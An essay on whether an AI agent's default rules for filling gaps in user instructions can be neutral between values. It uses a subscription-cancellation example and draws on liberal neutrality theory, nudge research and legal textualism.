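# Whether an AI agent can fill gaps in its instructions without taking a side on values

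## What instructions leave open and why something must fill the gap

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting, for instance by sending, buying, cancelling or deleting, and not only by answering questions. The user is the person whose instruction the agent carries out. The developer is the company that trains the agent and writes its standing rules. (The word has another sense in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, where a developer is a customer who builds software on those models.)

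People instruct agents in ordinary language, which never covers everything. Someone who asks a colleague to book a table for Friday does not add that the restaurant should be open that evening or that the meal should be affordable. The colleague fills in these details, and an agent has to do the same. A gap is a matter that the instruction does not settle but that the agent must settle in order to act. A fallback rule, or default, is the rule the agent uses to settle a gap when nothing the user said decides it.

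The question of whether any such rule can be neutral between people's values belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the work that helps answer it is older than AI. Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can avoid taking sides between its citizens' ways of life, moral philosophers about whether doing harm is worse than letting it happen, and lawyers about what to do when a contract does not cover what went wrong.

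### Kinds of gap

An instruction is ambiguous when its words fit two or more distinct things, as in "Send the draft to Chris" when the user knows two people called Chris. It is vague when its words have one meaning but no sharp boundary, as in "Answer the urgent emails". It is silent on any matter its words do not address, as "Order a cake for Saturday" is on price. Two of a user's instructions conflict when the agent cannot carry out both, as with "Keep the report to one page" and "Include every chart" when the charts fill three pages.

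Ambiguity, vagueness, silence and conflict call for different remedies. Ambiguity about which Chris the user means can be removed by a single fact. No fact will show where urgency begins, so somebody has to draw a line. Silence about the price of the cake is easy to miss because nothing in the instruction draws attention to it. When the user's two demands conflict, the agent needs a way to rank them. OpenAI's rule for its own models is that a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal authority, unless the later one appears to be a mistake. This is already a fallback rule, and it favours what the user said most recently over what she may have said with more care.

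Researchers who test agents tend to sort gaps by subject. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full instruction asks for a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal identifies the file without asking for any particular result. *LHAW* (2026) derives a similar list (goal, constraint, input and context) from the errors agents made in 33 tasks when information was missing. Even a single verb can leave a gap, such as "finalize" in an example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), which can mean saving a document or doing something further with it.

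Each incomplete task in *AM-Bench* has a complete original, and Huang and colleagues score the agent against that original, including requirements the agent never saw. This is a reasonable way to measure performance, but a real user may have no complete original in mind. If she has never thought about the matter, there may be no wish yet for the agent to discover.

### The subscriptions example

A short instruction can leave several gaps. A user tells her agent, "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use." She makes five monthly payments, and the agent can find out the following about them.

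| Subscription | Monthly price | What the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Films | €15, rising to €19 next month | She has watched nothing for four months |
| Cloud backup | €10 | She has never opened it; it holds the only copy of her photos, which the provider erases 30 days after cancellation |
| Charity gift | €20 | It is a regular donation |
| Family music plan | €17 | Only her brother uses it |
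| Gym | €40 | She has not gone since an injury; the gym no longer offers her price to new members |

The total is €102 now and €106 next month.

"Use" is ambiguous. She has never opened the backup but relies on it every day, so whether she uses it depends on which of these counts as use. "I" is also ambiguous for the music plan, since she pays and her brother listens. "Don't use" is vague as well. Four months without a film may be long enough to count, but perhaps not for someone who watches films only in winter. The charity gift fits the sentence badly, because nobody uses a donation, and a person could sensibly deny that it is a subscription.

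She did not mention the rise in the film price, a gym price that she could not get back, or the photos. She also did not say whether a gym she temporarily can't visit counts as one she doesn't use. Her instruction contains no conflict on its own, but it would conflict with an earlier one if she had told the agent a month before, "Make sure I never lose my photos".

She could keep or cancel each of the five subscriptions, which gives 32 possible outcomes, from keeping all five at €106 next month to cancelling all five and paying nothing. Some outcomes are hard to reconcile with any reading of her words, but several fit at least one reading. People who agreed on every fact in the table could still disagree about which of those was best. One would put the savings first, another the brother's music, and a third might think the charity should be cancelled last.

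### The claim that gaps put to the test

Whether an AI can fill gaps neutrally matters to the debate over what AI systems should be for. *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment*, which S.K. republished with comments, presents a choice between an AI that acts on its own ethical principles and an obedient one that executes human instructions and does nothing else. Defenders of instruction-following AI say that it carries the user's values and not the developer's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) adds that developers would not need to solve the hard problem of specifying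 human values precisely. The claim that the AI carries only the user's values is easiest to believe when the instruction is complete. In a gap, the user has given no instruction to follow, so it is unclear what executing instructions and doing nothing else would mean, yet something will still decide whether the photos survive. Defenders accept that an AI must go beyond the words of its instructions. Boaz Barak's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) calls for AIs that "reasonably generalize our intent into new situations", *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats skill at inferring the missing parts of a request as part of following instructions well, and OpenAI describes its defaults as a "best guess" for cases where nobody has stated a preference. The defenders' claim holds if the guess depends only on the user, but if it depends on somebody else's view of what matters, the AI is again acting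 on the developer's values.

### Why some rule is unavoidable

An agent that stops or asks when its instructions leave a gap still affects what happens to the user. If it stops, all five payments continue, the film price goes up, and next month the user pays €106, part of it for things she wanted to be rid of. If it asks while she is away for three weeks, the result is the same until she replies, and replying takes the attention she hoped to save by delegating. Asking may still be the best response, but it is one of several and burdens some users more than others, and an agent that always asks is following a fallback rule.

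The best-known version of this argument concerns employers and governments. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) begins with a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to leave them best off in her own judgement, to give them what she thinks they would choose on their own, to make them as obese as possible, or at random, but she has to put it in some order. Similarly, an employer has to decide what happens to staff who never return the pension form, and lawmakers have to decide what applies when an employment contract does not mention holidays or dismissal.

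These starting points have large effects because many people never move away from them. Sunstein and Thaler report that initial enrolment in one retirement plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when workers had to opt out instead of opting in. Most of the workers also kept the default 3 percent contribution rate, which fewer than 1 percent of earlier recruits had chosen. Car insurance provided a natural experiment, in which drivers in New Jersey started with a cheap policy and no right to sue, and about 20 percent bought the full right. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with the full right at a higher premium, and 75 percent kept it.

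Sunstein and Thaler consider an employer that refuses to set any default and makes every worker choose. They call this coerced choosing and reply that it is "simply another option among many", because some people would prefer not to choose and the employer overrides that preference. It also leads to higher enrolment than an opt-in system and lower enrolment than an automatic one. An agent that asks its user a question also pushes her to choose, but only mildly, because she can ignore it.

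The other way to avoid taking a side is to give people whatever they would have chosen anyway. Sunstein and Thaler answer that in some cases people have no firm preference until someone presents the options, and the presentation then shapes their choice. The gym membership could easily be one of those cases. "You are paying €40 a month for nothing" and "You will lose your price for good" are both fair descriptions, and the same user might cancel after hearing the first but not the second.

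### Influence and steering

Sunstein and Thaler conclude from this that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided", where paternalism means influencing people's choices to make them better off. Critics accept that something must come first in the line but deny that this conclusion follows. In his 2010 essay *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, Whitman objected that whoever sets a default could follow customary expectations instead of a theory of what is good for people, and that many areas of life need no default at all. Thaler replied in the same exchange that an employer still has to do something about staff who forget to pick a health plan. It can repeat last year's choice, enrol them in nothing, pick a plan at random or force them to decide. He thought custom was a reactionary standard, and offered to rename his own policy "Best Guess", meaning a guess at what people would choose with enough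 time and expertise. OpenAI also uses the words "best guess" for its defaults.

*Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length the objection from Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. They argue that deliberately shaping a customer's choices "imposes the will of one agent on another", whereas a customer influenced by a layout by accident, even just as strongly, is subject to nobody's will. They grant that shaping must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, but argue that some influence can be unavoidable even when deliberate steering is avoidable.

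Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, concede most of this. They write that paternalism is avoidable, since some of the cafeteria director's options have nothing to do with her customers' welfare. They also accept that surroundings unavoidably influence choice, but consider this a trivial point that the critics never denied. They then defend a narrower version of the argument, about a manager who can reliably predict what customers will take under every available layout, including the current one. If she leaves that layout alone, she does so knowing what it will cause, and Ivanković and Moles see little moral difference between her and a manager who built the same layout on purpose. A novice who understands the effect of only one arrangement differs from her because he could have refrained from using it. The narrower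 argument removes the advantage that the untouched layout seemed to have, without favouring any particular layout.

Developers of agents resemble the expert more than the novice, because they can run the same instruction thousands of times under different rules and count how often the photos survive. These tests will not show what a particular user wants, but Ivanković and Moles ask only for predictions about groups. They also think the argument is strongest when someone builds an arrangement from scratch and has no earlier one to leave alone. A newly trained agent seems to be such a case.

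The agent's position is more serious than that of a cafeteria or pension plan in one respect, because its fallback rule is harder to opt out of. Sunstein and Thaler reassure readers that people remain free to opt out of defaults. A user opts out of a fallback rule by giving further instructions, which she can do only if she notices the gap. If she notices it 30 days after the backup ends, it is too late for her instructions to help with the photos.

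The inevitability argument therefore establishes only that some fallback rule will operate and that a developer who tests its agents will know roughly what that rule does. It does not establish that the developer must choose the rule for its results. A developer might choose a rule because users find it easy to predict, and whether such a reason would make the rule neutral depends on what neutrality requires.

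### The candidate rules

There are six main candidates for filling the gap. Under a literal reading, the agent carries out the words and adds nothing. Under minimal action, it does the least the instruction allows. Under the status quo rule, it leaves alone whatever the user did not ask to change. The agent can also guess what the user would have wanted, either from what it knows about her or from what most people in her position would have chosen (what lawyers call a majoritarian default). It can ask her and wait for the answer, or it can choose at random among the readings her words permit.

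## What neutrality means in the debate about the liberal state

Political philosophers have given neutrality several precise meanings, and a fallback rule can be neutral in one sense and partial in another. They developed these meanings while debating whether a state may favour some of its citizens' conceptions of the good, which are their views of what makes a life or an outcome worth having. For example, one citizen thinks the best life is a devout one, her neighbour would rather climb mountains, and both pay taxes to the same state.

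### Why liberals asked for a neutral state

The demand for neutrality grew out of religious toleration. *Neutrality and Utility* (Arneson, 1990) describes a tolerant state as one that does not pursue policies aimed at favouring one sect over another. Liberal philosophers of the 1970s and 1980s wanted the state to apply the same restraint to every dispute about how to live.

Doppelt and Arneson (2002), in *Justice and human good*, summarise an argument for state neutrality that starts from the state's use of force. A legitimate state does not coerce people to comply with principles they could reasonably reject. People can reasonably reject any controversial view of the good life, so the state should not coerce anyone to live by one. By this standard, the state could outlaw theft but could not require everyone to keep the Sabbath.

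Another argument for neutrality starts from respect. People can think and act for reasons, and on this view the state respects them by justifying its laws with reasons they could share. Since reasonable citizens disagree about what a good life is, those reasons will be ones that leave that question aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) records Joseph Raz's objection that people can revise their views, so a state might respect a person's powers of reason while thinking her present opinions mistaken. Martha Nussbaum answers that some doctrines are so much a part of a person's search for meaning that a state that disparages them ranks her below her fellow citizens. Her answer works best for convictions close to a person's sense of who she is, which a monthly gift to charity may well express but a film subscription seldom does.

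Opponents of neutrality in this debate are called perfectionists. They hold that some ways of living are better than others and that the state should sometimes help people towards the better ones.

### Four senses of neutrality

Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, complains that most political philosophers know whether they are for or against neutrality but are confused about what "it" is. He lists versions concerned with the aims of legislators, the proper functions of the state and the enforcement of moral character, among others. Alan Patten gives the clearest classification in another essay called *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). He imagines a state that adopts a policy P with intentions I and predictable effects E. Each sense of neutrality is a condition on I, P or E.

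| Sense | Letter | The state violates it when |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality of aim | I | it adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful |
| Neutrality of justification | I | its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good |
| Neutrality of effects | E | a policy makes one conception more or less successful, measured from an appropriate baseline, and the state does not offset this by changing the success of its rivals to the same degree |
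| Neutrality of treatment | P | its policies are more accommodating of some conceptions than of others |

A baseline is the state of affairs from which one measures help, harm or change. A policy accommodates a conception of the good if, together with whatever else is needed, it can be expected to make that conception more successful. Success is measured by how many people hold the conception and how easily they can live by it.

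A policy can be neutral in its justification but not in its aim. Suppose a minister subsidises churches in order to fill them, because he believes that churchgoers commit fewer crimes. He aims to make religion more successful, so he violates neutrality of aim. His fundamental reason is to reduce crime, which involves no judgement about the value of a religious life, so he satisfies neutrality of justification. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) quotes John Rawls's requirement that the state do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another, which is a version of neutrality of aim.

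### Patten's dilemma and his way out

Patten thinks that the older senses fail in opposite directions. Imagine a government that makes the majority's church official. Its ministers have no view on whether the church's teaching is true or valuable. They make it official only because they expect this to make the state look more legitimate and so easier to run. The policy is neutral if judged by its intentions, yet an official church is one of the clearest examples of a state taking sides.

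Almost no policy is neutral in its effects. When people are free to leave, boring and unpopular ways of life lose members whom a more coercive regime would have forced to stay. A fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not believe that the state owes either group compensation, so they cannot really believe that it has a general duty to be neutral in its effects.

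Neutrality of treatment, Patten's own proposal, equalises what the state puts in. He compares the state to a philanthropist with two worthy projects to support. She could give them whatever sums would make them equally successful, or she could give each the same sum. Both policies are coherent, but they usually divide the money differently.

Patten's main example is a public field where the town has so far banned team sports. The town now lets any group sign up to play whatever it likes. Many residents want softball and a few want cricket. The softball players soon have regular games, but the cricketers still cannot find enough people for a match. The effects are very unequal, even measured by how easily people can pursue what they care about. But the town has given both groups the same right, and Patten expects most people to agree that it has not taken sides.

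A state can also treat ways of life unequally when its aims and effects seem neutral. If it taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 percent and those used in a rival one at 25 percent, it accommodates the second less. That holds even if the legislators had no view about which was better and the tax difference changed nobody's allegiance.

A state can treat conceptions of the good life equally by not intervening, for example by leaving people to buy what they like in the market. It can provide things that nearly every way of life needs, such as a fire service that protects synagogues and squash clubs alike. Or it can help each conception in its own way, building a skateboard park for some people and then a swimming pool for others.

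Patten defends equal treatment on grounds of fairness. If a town builds an expensive lacrosse stadium out of general taxes, people who dislike lacrosse have to pay for other people's enjoyment. This leaves them less money for their own pursuits, so they lack what Patten calls a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning a fair chance to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. The state therefore has a pro tanto reason to be neutral, which always has some weight but which other reasons can outweigh.

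Patten knows that fairness can also mean equal success. He admits that someone who stands by while a bully attacks a weaker person can hardly claim to be neutral. But a town committed to equal success would have to support cricket until it did as well as softball, or hold softball back. Denise Réaume has come close to accepting this. De Vries (2020), in *Against hands-on neutrality*, reports her suggestion that the town might owe the cricketers a "Cricket Appreciation Day" picnic. Patten finds such duties hard to believe in, but he admits that his view depends on the theory that justice concerns the resources people receive and not how well they fare with them.

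### Whether neutrality of treatment escapes

Chiara Cordelli, who defends neutrality of justification, tested Patten's theory with invented cases, which Patten describes and answers in *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*. In one, a state treats all conceptions of the good equally, but only because a theological doctrine tells it to. Its treatment is neutral, but Cordelli thinks its laws plainly are not. In another, a state sends humanitarian aid through a religious organisation because that organisation delivers it most effectively. The treatment is unequal, since one religious body receives money, but Cordelli sees no preference for religion in it. If she is right, neutrality of treatment is too permissive in the first case and too strict in the second, the same faults Patten found in its rivals.

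Patten replies that a charitable observer would justify the first state's laws by equality and ignore the theology, and that one could add a separate principle against religious motives. He more or less agrees that the aid is non-neutral treatment, but says it may still be justified. These are fair answers, but they mean that neutrality of treatment no longer captures everything people mean by taking sides, and that finding a policy non-neutral no longer settles whether it is wrong. Patten concedes more on another of Cordelli's cases, in which a state favours one religion only in its symbols, without affecting anybody's opportunities. This seems to violate something, and Patten now thinks that fair access to the state's symbols must be a further basis for neutrality.

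Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a different test, under which a state may favour a struggling minority culture so long as it would do the same for the majority if their positions were reversed. Patten offers the counterexample of a football referee who favours the losing team to make the match more exciting. The referee passes this test because he would favour the other side if it were losing, but few spectators would call him neutral.

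The choice of baseline causes a deeper problem. A law against burglary hinders burglars compared with a world without law, but compared with a world where people are secure in their homes, it takes nothing from burglars that they were entitled to. The second baseline is surely better, but preferring it requires judging that people ought to be secure in their homes. Patten's theory requires a judgement of this kind too. In the version De Vries discusses, the baseline is a society that protects basic liberties and distributes social and economic goods fairly. A citizen who opposes those liberties finds life harder there but has no grounds to complain about neutrality, because the baseline already includes the liberties. Somebody with a different theory of justice would choose a different baseline and could reach different verdicts on the same policy.

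De Vries also objects to the choice of which conceptions the state should compare. If a town builds a skateboard park, Patten thinks it may owe swimmers and squash players something similar, but he does not suggest that it owes anything to churchgoers or concert audiences. Citizens who dislike all sport therefore pay for the park and then pay again to compensate the people who wanted a pool. De Vries concludes that the whole family of views fails to treat citizens as equals. That conclusion may be hasty, since Patten could widen the comparison, but this would make equal treatment far harder to achieve. Someone has to decide which conceptions are rivals before anyone can compare how the state treats them.

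### Upstream and downstream

Patten can accept that his baseline is a moral choice because he never claimed to stand outside morality. He distinguishes upstream from downstream neutrality. Upstream neutrality is a standpoint that comes before all other values, favours no conception of the good, and could be used to derive the principles of justice. Downstream neutrality is a stance that someone adopts in a particular kind of conflict because of other values that are not neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. The drafters of a constitution might protect all opinions equally because they believe that open argument reveals the truth.

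Rawls's original position is the best-known candidate for an upstream standpoint. It is a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be or what they will value. They do assume that they will want more rather than less of what Rawls calls primary goods, which include liberties and wealth. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that this assumption already contains a view of the good, because it suits someone who wants to follow her own path without obstruction better than someone whose idea of a good life depends on how a whole community lives. As Piper explains the objection in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a person of the second kind might emerge from the original position bound to social arrangements that violate her deepest convictions. Adina Schwartz had a similar worry about a socialist who discovers that she agreed to a society built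 on a preference for more wealth when she would rather have less.

In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel later described the general suspicion behind such objections, that liberal impartiality is "a sham" and that liberals' pleas for restraint hide a campaign for a secular and individualistic morality, "against religion and in favor of sex, roughly". But he noted that liberals also try to justify toleration to the devout, which he counted as some evidence of good faith.

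Downstream neutrality survives Nagel's objection because its defenders admit from the start that their founding value is a particular one. But relying on that value limits their argument. Patten's state has no reason to be neutral towards conceptions of the good that would deny other people the chance to pursue theirs, and the argument gives no reason to want neutrality to anyone who does not care about self-determination. *The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2004) reaches a similar position for different reasons. It argues that neutrality is unsustainable at the very abstract level where some liberals wanted it, but remains a valuable ideal for particular questions that a government would do better not to decide, such as which religion is true.

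### What the critics reject

Perfectionists object to more than the upstream version of neutrality. Raz argued that valuable ways of life often need public support and that strict neutrality would endanger "many cherished aspects of our culture". He thought that many ways of life are good and cannot be combined or ranked, but that some are worthless and the state may discourage them. A perfectionist of this sort could accept neutrality among the good ways of life, but not between these and the worthless ones.

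In *Beyond Neutrality*, George Sher argues that no reason is in principle inadmissible in politics. Patten quotes him as holding that governments may promote the good as legitimately as private individuals may. Sher rejects arguments for neutrality based on autonomy, respect for autonomy, the dangers of a state that takes sides, and scepticism about the good. He then offers an objective account of the good for the state to promote.

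Richard Arneson, who called one of his papers on liberal neutrality an autopsy, writes in *Description of Research* that he has always resisted the idea that a society could be just whether or not its members are "leading genuinely good lives". Patten discusses Arneson's example of a state that receives a windfall and uses it to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers, so that nobody seems to be treated unfairly. Patten replies that the subsidy can still be unfair to people who prefer musicals, because if it draws others away to opera, tickets for musicals may become more expensive and the shows worse. He grants that a small subsidy could be right if it saved opera from disappearing. Here the two sides disagree about how much weight neutrality should have, and neither holds that it must always prevail.

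### Two ways of handling the subscriptions

The scheme applies to agents with little change. A developer with intentions I gives its agent a fallback rule P, which will predictably have effects E on the agent's users. The rival conceptions of the good belong to different users who type the same sentence.

Suppose two users have the same five payments and give the same instruction, "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use." One, the saver, wants as much of her money back as possible. The other, the giver, considers the donation and her brother's music the best things she pays for. Neither cares about films or the gym, and both would be sorry to lose the photos in the cloud backup.

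Under what might be called the log rule, the agent cancels every payment for which it finds no sign that the user herself opened, watched or visited anything in the past month. If her injury happened more than a month ago, it cancels all five. The developer chose the rule because sign-in records are easy to check and users can predict the result. Neither reason involves a judgement about thrift or generosity, so the rule satisfies neutrality of justification. It fails neutrality of effects because, compared with a baseline in which the payments continue, both users save €106 a month from next month and are about to lose their photos, but only the giver has also lost the two things she valued most.

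The exemption rule is the log rule with one exception: the agent never cancels a payment that benefits somebody else. Under this rule, the agent cancels the films, the backup and the gym, and keeps the donation and the music. Measured from the same baseline, each user now saves €69 a month and loses her photos, and neither loses anything else she cares about. The effects on these two users are equal, but the justification is not neutral, because the developer added the exception on the basis of its staff's belief that generosity is nobler than thrift.

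The second verdict depends on the baseline. Suppose we instead measure effects from the outcome in which the agent cancels everything, on the ground that this is the most natural meaning of the instruction. The exemption rule then costs the saver €37 a month that she wanted back, while the giver keeps what she hoped to keep. The log rule also cancels everything, so on this baseline it makes no difference to anyone and its effects are neutral. The instruction doesn't determine which baseline is correct. Even on the first baseline, the exemption rule's effects are equal only for some users, as Patten's argument implies. A third user who is counting the weeks until she can return to the gym would lose the gym as well as her photos.

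Under neutrality of treatment, the exemption rule is clearly not neutral, because it favours giving much as a lower tax rate would. The log rule is harder to judge. The agent applies one test to every payment, as the town applied one rule to every sport, but a donation cannot pass because nobody opens or visits it. The cricketers only lacked players, whereas a user who values giving faces a test that her donations will always fail. Patten can compare the philanthropist's cheques in money, but the tests that an agent applies to a gym, a backup and a gift have no common unit, so anyone who calls the treatment equal has already decided what to count.

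His example of the fire service is more helpful here. An agent that downloaded the photos before cancelling the backup would provide something that the saver, the giver and the gym-goer all want. It could do so without ranking their values, although it would still have to decide whether the instruction allowed it to download them.

### Reasons that nobody can observe

A developer could keep the exemption rule and change only its reason, for example by saying that users complain more often when a cancellation affects somebody else. The agent would then do what it did before, and the rule would satisfy neutrality of justification.

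Sher noticed the same difficulty with laws. Grill (2012), in *Neutrality as a Constraint on Political Reasoning*, discusses three definitions Sher considered. If a law is neutrally justifiable whenever some possible argument for it has only neutral premises, every law qualifies, since a bad argument with neutral premises is always available. Also requiring the argument to be sound and to favour the law over every alternative would exclude nearly all laws. Sher settled on requiring a reasonably strong argument with neutral premises and nothing implausible or obviously fallacious in it. Grill replies that this leaves the verdict to whoever is deliberating, so a non-neutral law could become neutral if legislators repealed it and passed it again after thinking of different reasons. Grill prefers to treat neutrality as a filter that excludes non-neutral reasons from any deliberation about a law,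 rather than as a way to classify the law itself.

For a developer, Grill's filter would apply to the discussions in which its staff choose the defaults. Outsiders could look for compliance in any reasons the company publishes, but they could not confirm it by testing the agent, because the agent would make the same cancellations whether its rule was chosen for a good reason or a bad one. A tester can, however, measure a rule's effects without knowing why it was chosen, if she has chosen a baseline.

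Some defaults may have no reasons behind them, because an agent can pick up a habit from its training data that nobody at the company chose. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* lists reliance on biased human data as one cause of partiality in AI systems. There are no reasons to examine until the developer discovers the habit and decides whether to keep it. If the developer keeps it, it resembles the manager in the previous section who knows what a layout does and leaves it alone.

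### How far an agent resembles a state

The argument from coercion applies only weakly to agents. A state can fine or imprison people who disobey, and they cannot easily leave, whereas a user can overrule her agent or stop using it. If coercion were the only reason for neutrality, a developer would have little if any duty to be neutral.

Unlike a state, an agent is also supposed to be partial, because it works for one person. If its user has told it that thrift matters most to her, it should manage her accounts accordingly and not give her brother's idea of the good equal weight. Patten says that the fairness-based reason for neutrality does not apply to individuals in the way it applies to governments, and Grill reports the standard view that neutrality binds officials only in their role as officials. An agent that favours its user's conception of the good is therefore no more objectionable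 than an accountant who favours a client's. Neutrality becomes an issue when the user has not said what she prefers. In that case the developer might be taking sides, since its rule applies both to users who would rather save and to users who would rather give.

At that level the comparison with a state is closer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that the abstract principles of the debate extend to private actors such as AI developers. The number of people affected is a good reason to agree. An accountant with odd views about charity affects a few dozen clients, who can compare her with other accountants, but one developer's fallback rule can apply to millions of users, most of whom will never learn that a rule was involved. Users can overrule the agent, but as the photos showed, that is of little use to someone who has not noticed the gap in their instructions.

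A common rule can also affect people who did not want what it gave them. Patten makes this point about states that lure citizens away from a way of life the state considers inferior. Those who keep to that way of life lose economies of scale, so the things they care about become more expensive and perhaps worse. If agents everywhere cancelled gym memberships after a month without a visit, gyms might raise their fees or close, which would affect members who still went, whatever their own agents did.

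People who are not users have the weakest position. A democratic state gives a vote to most of the people its policies affect, but the brother cannot overrule an agent that is not his, and the charity does not even know there was an instruction. The user is entitled to stop paying for either, so neither can complain if she chooses to, but the log rule stops the payments when she may not have chosen anything. If a million users in her situation gave the same instruction, charities would lose €20 million a month. The developer could ask users of every outlook whether they approve, as *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) did with 7,434 people to judge chatbots' answers on political issues, but a survey of users would still leave out the charities.

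In one respect, neutrality should be easier for a developer than for a government, because an agent need not fill a gap in the same way for everyone. De Vries points out that a state with many languages can afford to offer its services in only some of them, and that a country with a common day of rest has to choose a day. These choices inevitably suit some citizens better than others. An agent, by contrast, could keep the giver's donation and cancel the saver's if it could tell the two apart without relying on the developer's opinion of either.

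## Reading the words literally

An agent could try to stay out of disputes about values by doing what the user's words say and adding nothing. This fallback rule, called literal reading, closely resembles an approach in law, and lawyers have made the most detailed case for it. A judge applying a statute and an agent following an instruction both have to act on words written by someone with authority, in a situation the writer may never have imagined.

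### The case for holding to the text

Textualism is the view that judges should apply what a statute's words mean, not what the legislature hoped to achieve. Antonin Scalia, a US Supreme Court justice from 1986 to 2016, defended it in a 1995 lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Scalia thought that a judge who looks behind the words for the legislature's intent would end up asking what a wise and intelligent person should have meant, and would then find that the law meant what the judge thought it ought to mean.

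Scalia's main example was a case from 1892. A New York church had hired a rector from England, although a federal statute forbade bringing foreigners into the country under contract for "labor or service of any kind". The Supreme Court conceded that the contract fell within the letter of the statute, but ruled for the church because it could not believe that Congress had meant to punish such a thing. It also spent seven pages arguing that the United States was a religious nation. Scalia would have upheld the fine. He said that Congress can pass foolish statutes and that courts have no authority to rewrite them. He would correct only slips of expression, such as "defendant" where only "plaintiff" makes sense.

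Scalia also thought it unfair to hold people to something the lawgiver meant but did not publish. He compared this to the emperor Nero posting his edicts too high on the pillars for people to read. He and the lexicographer Bryan Garner later added that textualism makes the law more certain and so more predictable. *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) lists this claim among the movement's main justifications.

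Applied to agents, the argument would be that literal reading stops an agent from passing off its developer's wishes as the user's, lets her know in advance what the agent will do, and leaves her to correct her own mistakes. The worry about self-deception applies well, because an agent that asks what a sensible user would want probably gets its idea of "sensible" from training. The comparison with Nero does not apply, because the user wrote the instruction herself, unlike the people bound by a statute, and an agent that acts on what she meant lays no trap for her. The point about correction holds only in part. The user can word her next instruction better, just as a legislature can amend a statute after a ruling it dislikes, but this won't bring back photos that the backup provider has erased.

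### Three rulings on one verb

Scalia denied that he was a literalist. He wanted judges to read a text reasonably, neither strictly nor leniently, and he illustrated the difference with a case about "use," the verb in the subscriptions example. John Smith had offered to trade a gun for cocaine. A federal statute lengthened the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime, and in *Smith v. United States* (1993) the U.S. Supreme Court held that trading a gun for drugs was use. Scalia dissented, arguing that to use a gun is to use it as a weapon, which is what guns are for. He gave the example that someone who asks whether you use a cane is not asking about the antique one on display in your hallway.

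When the Court returned to the word two years later, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had written the majority opinion in *Smith*, wrote that "use" must mean more than possession because its dictionary definitions "imply action and implementation", as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. In *Watson v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that somebody who accepts a gun as payment for drugs does not use it, although under *Smith* the person who pays with the gun does.

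The user who says "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use" does use her cloud backup under Scalia's test, because the normal purpose of a backup is to hold a copy in case of need, and hers is holding one. She probably doesn't use it under O'Connor's dictionary test, since she has never opened it. Both tests are serious attempts to state the ordinary meaning of "use", but an agent would keep her photos only if it applied Scalia's.

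### What is said and what is implied

The philosopher Paul Grice separated what a speaker says from what she implies by saying it. Hearers work out what she implies by assuming that she is cooperating with them. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) begins with the textbook example, "Some boys play." The sentence is true even if every boy plays, but a speaker who knew that would have said "all", so the hearer concludes that not all do. Implications of this kind come with the word unless the context blocks them. Others depend entirely on the occasion. For example, "I wore gloves" means "no" only in answer to a question like "Did you leave fingerprints?"

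Grice observed that a speaker can withdraw an implication without contradicting herself, as in "Some boys play; in fact, they all do." The user implies that she wants to keep the subscriptions she uses, but she does not say so, because she could add, "and you may as well cancel the others too." An agent that attended only to what she said would have no instruction about the subscriptions she uses. She would not have told it to keep them, and it would leave them alone only because the rule of literal reading is to add nothing to her words.

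Under Grice's distinction, a literal reader can still rely on what a sentence says before any implication. Searle (2012), in *Literal meaning*, first published in 1978, argues that the literal meaning of many sentences also depends on unstated background assumptions, and that no speaker could put all of them into words. The word "cut" is not ambiguous, but cutting the grass and cutting a cake are different activities, and someone told to cut a cake who drove a lawnmower over it would not have done what he was told. Similarly, someone who orders a steak has not received what he ordered if it reaches his house encased in concrete, although he never mentioned concrete.

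"Cancel" works the same way. If an agent ended the gym membership by telling the gym that the user had died, it would literally have cancelled the membership. Many assumptions about honesty and about how people leave gyms rule this out, but none of them are stated in her six words.

Some philosophers of language reject Searle's conclusion and hold that sentences have meanings that do not depend on context. They may be right, but this would help an agent very little. It has to take one particular action, and it cannot use a sentence's meaning to choose between submitting the gym's cancellation form and falsely reporting a death if that meaning covers both.

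Urbina's *Reasons for Interpretation* repeats an example from Scott Soames, another philosopher of language. A doctor examines a gunshot wound and tells the patient, "You aren't going to die." She means that he will survive this wound, not that he will live forever. Soames concludes that even people who insist on fidelity to a text should look for what its author used the words to assert, which can differ from what the words mean by themselves.

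### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have debated the same problem since the 1950s using an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) thought the rule plainly covered a car but was less sure about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that for people to communicate, general words must have a core of settled meaning, where nobody doubts that they apply. He called the debatable cases around this core a penumbra.

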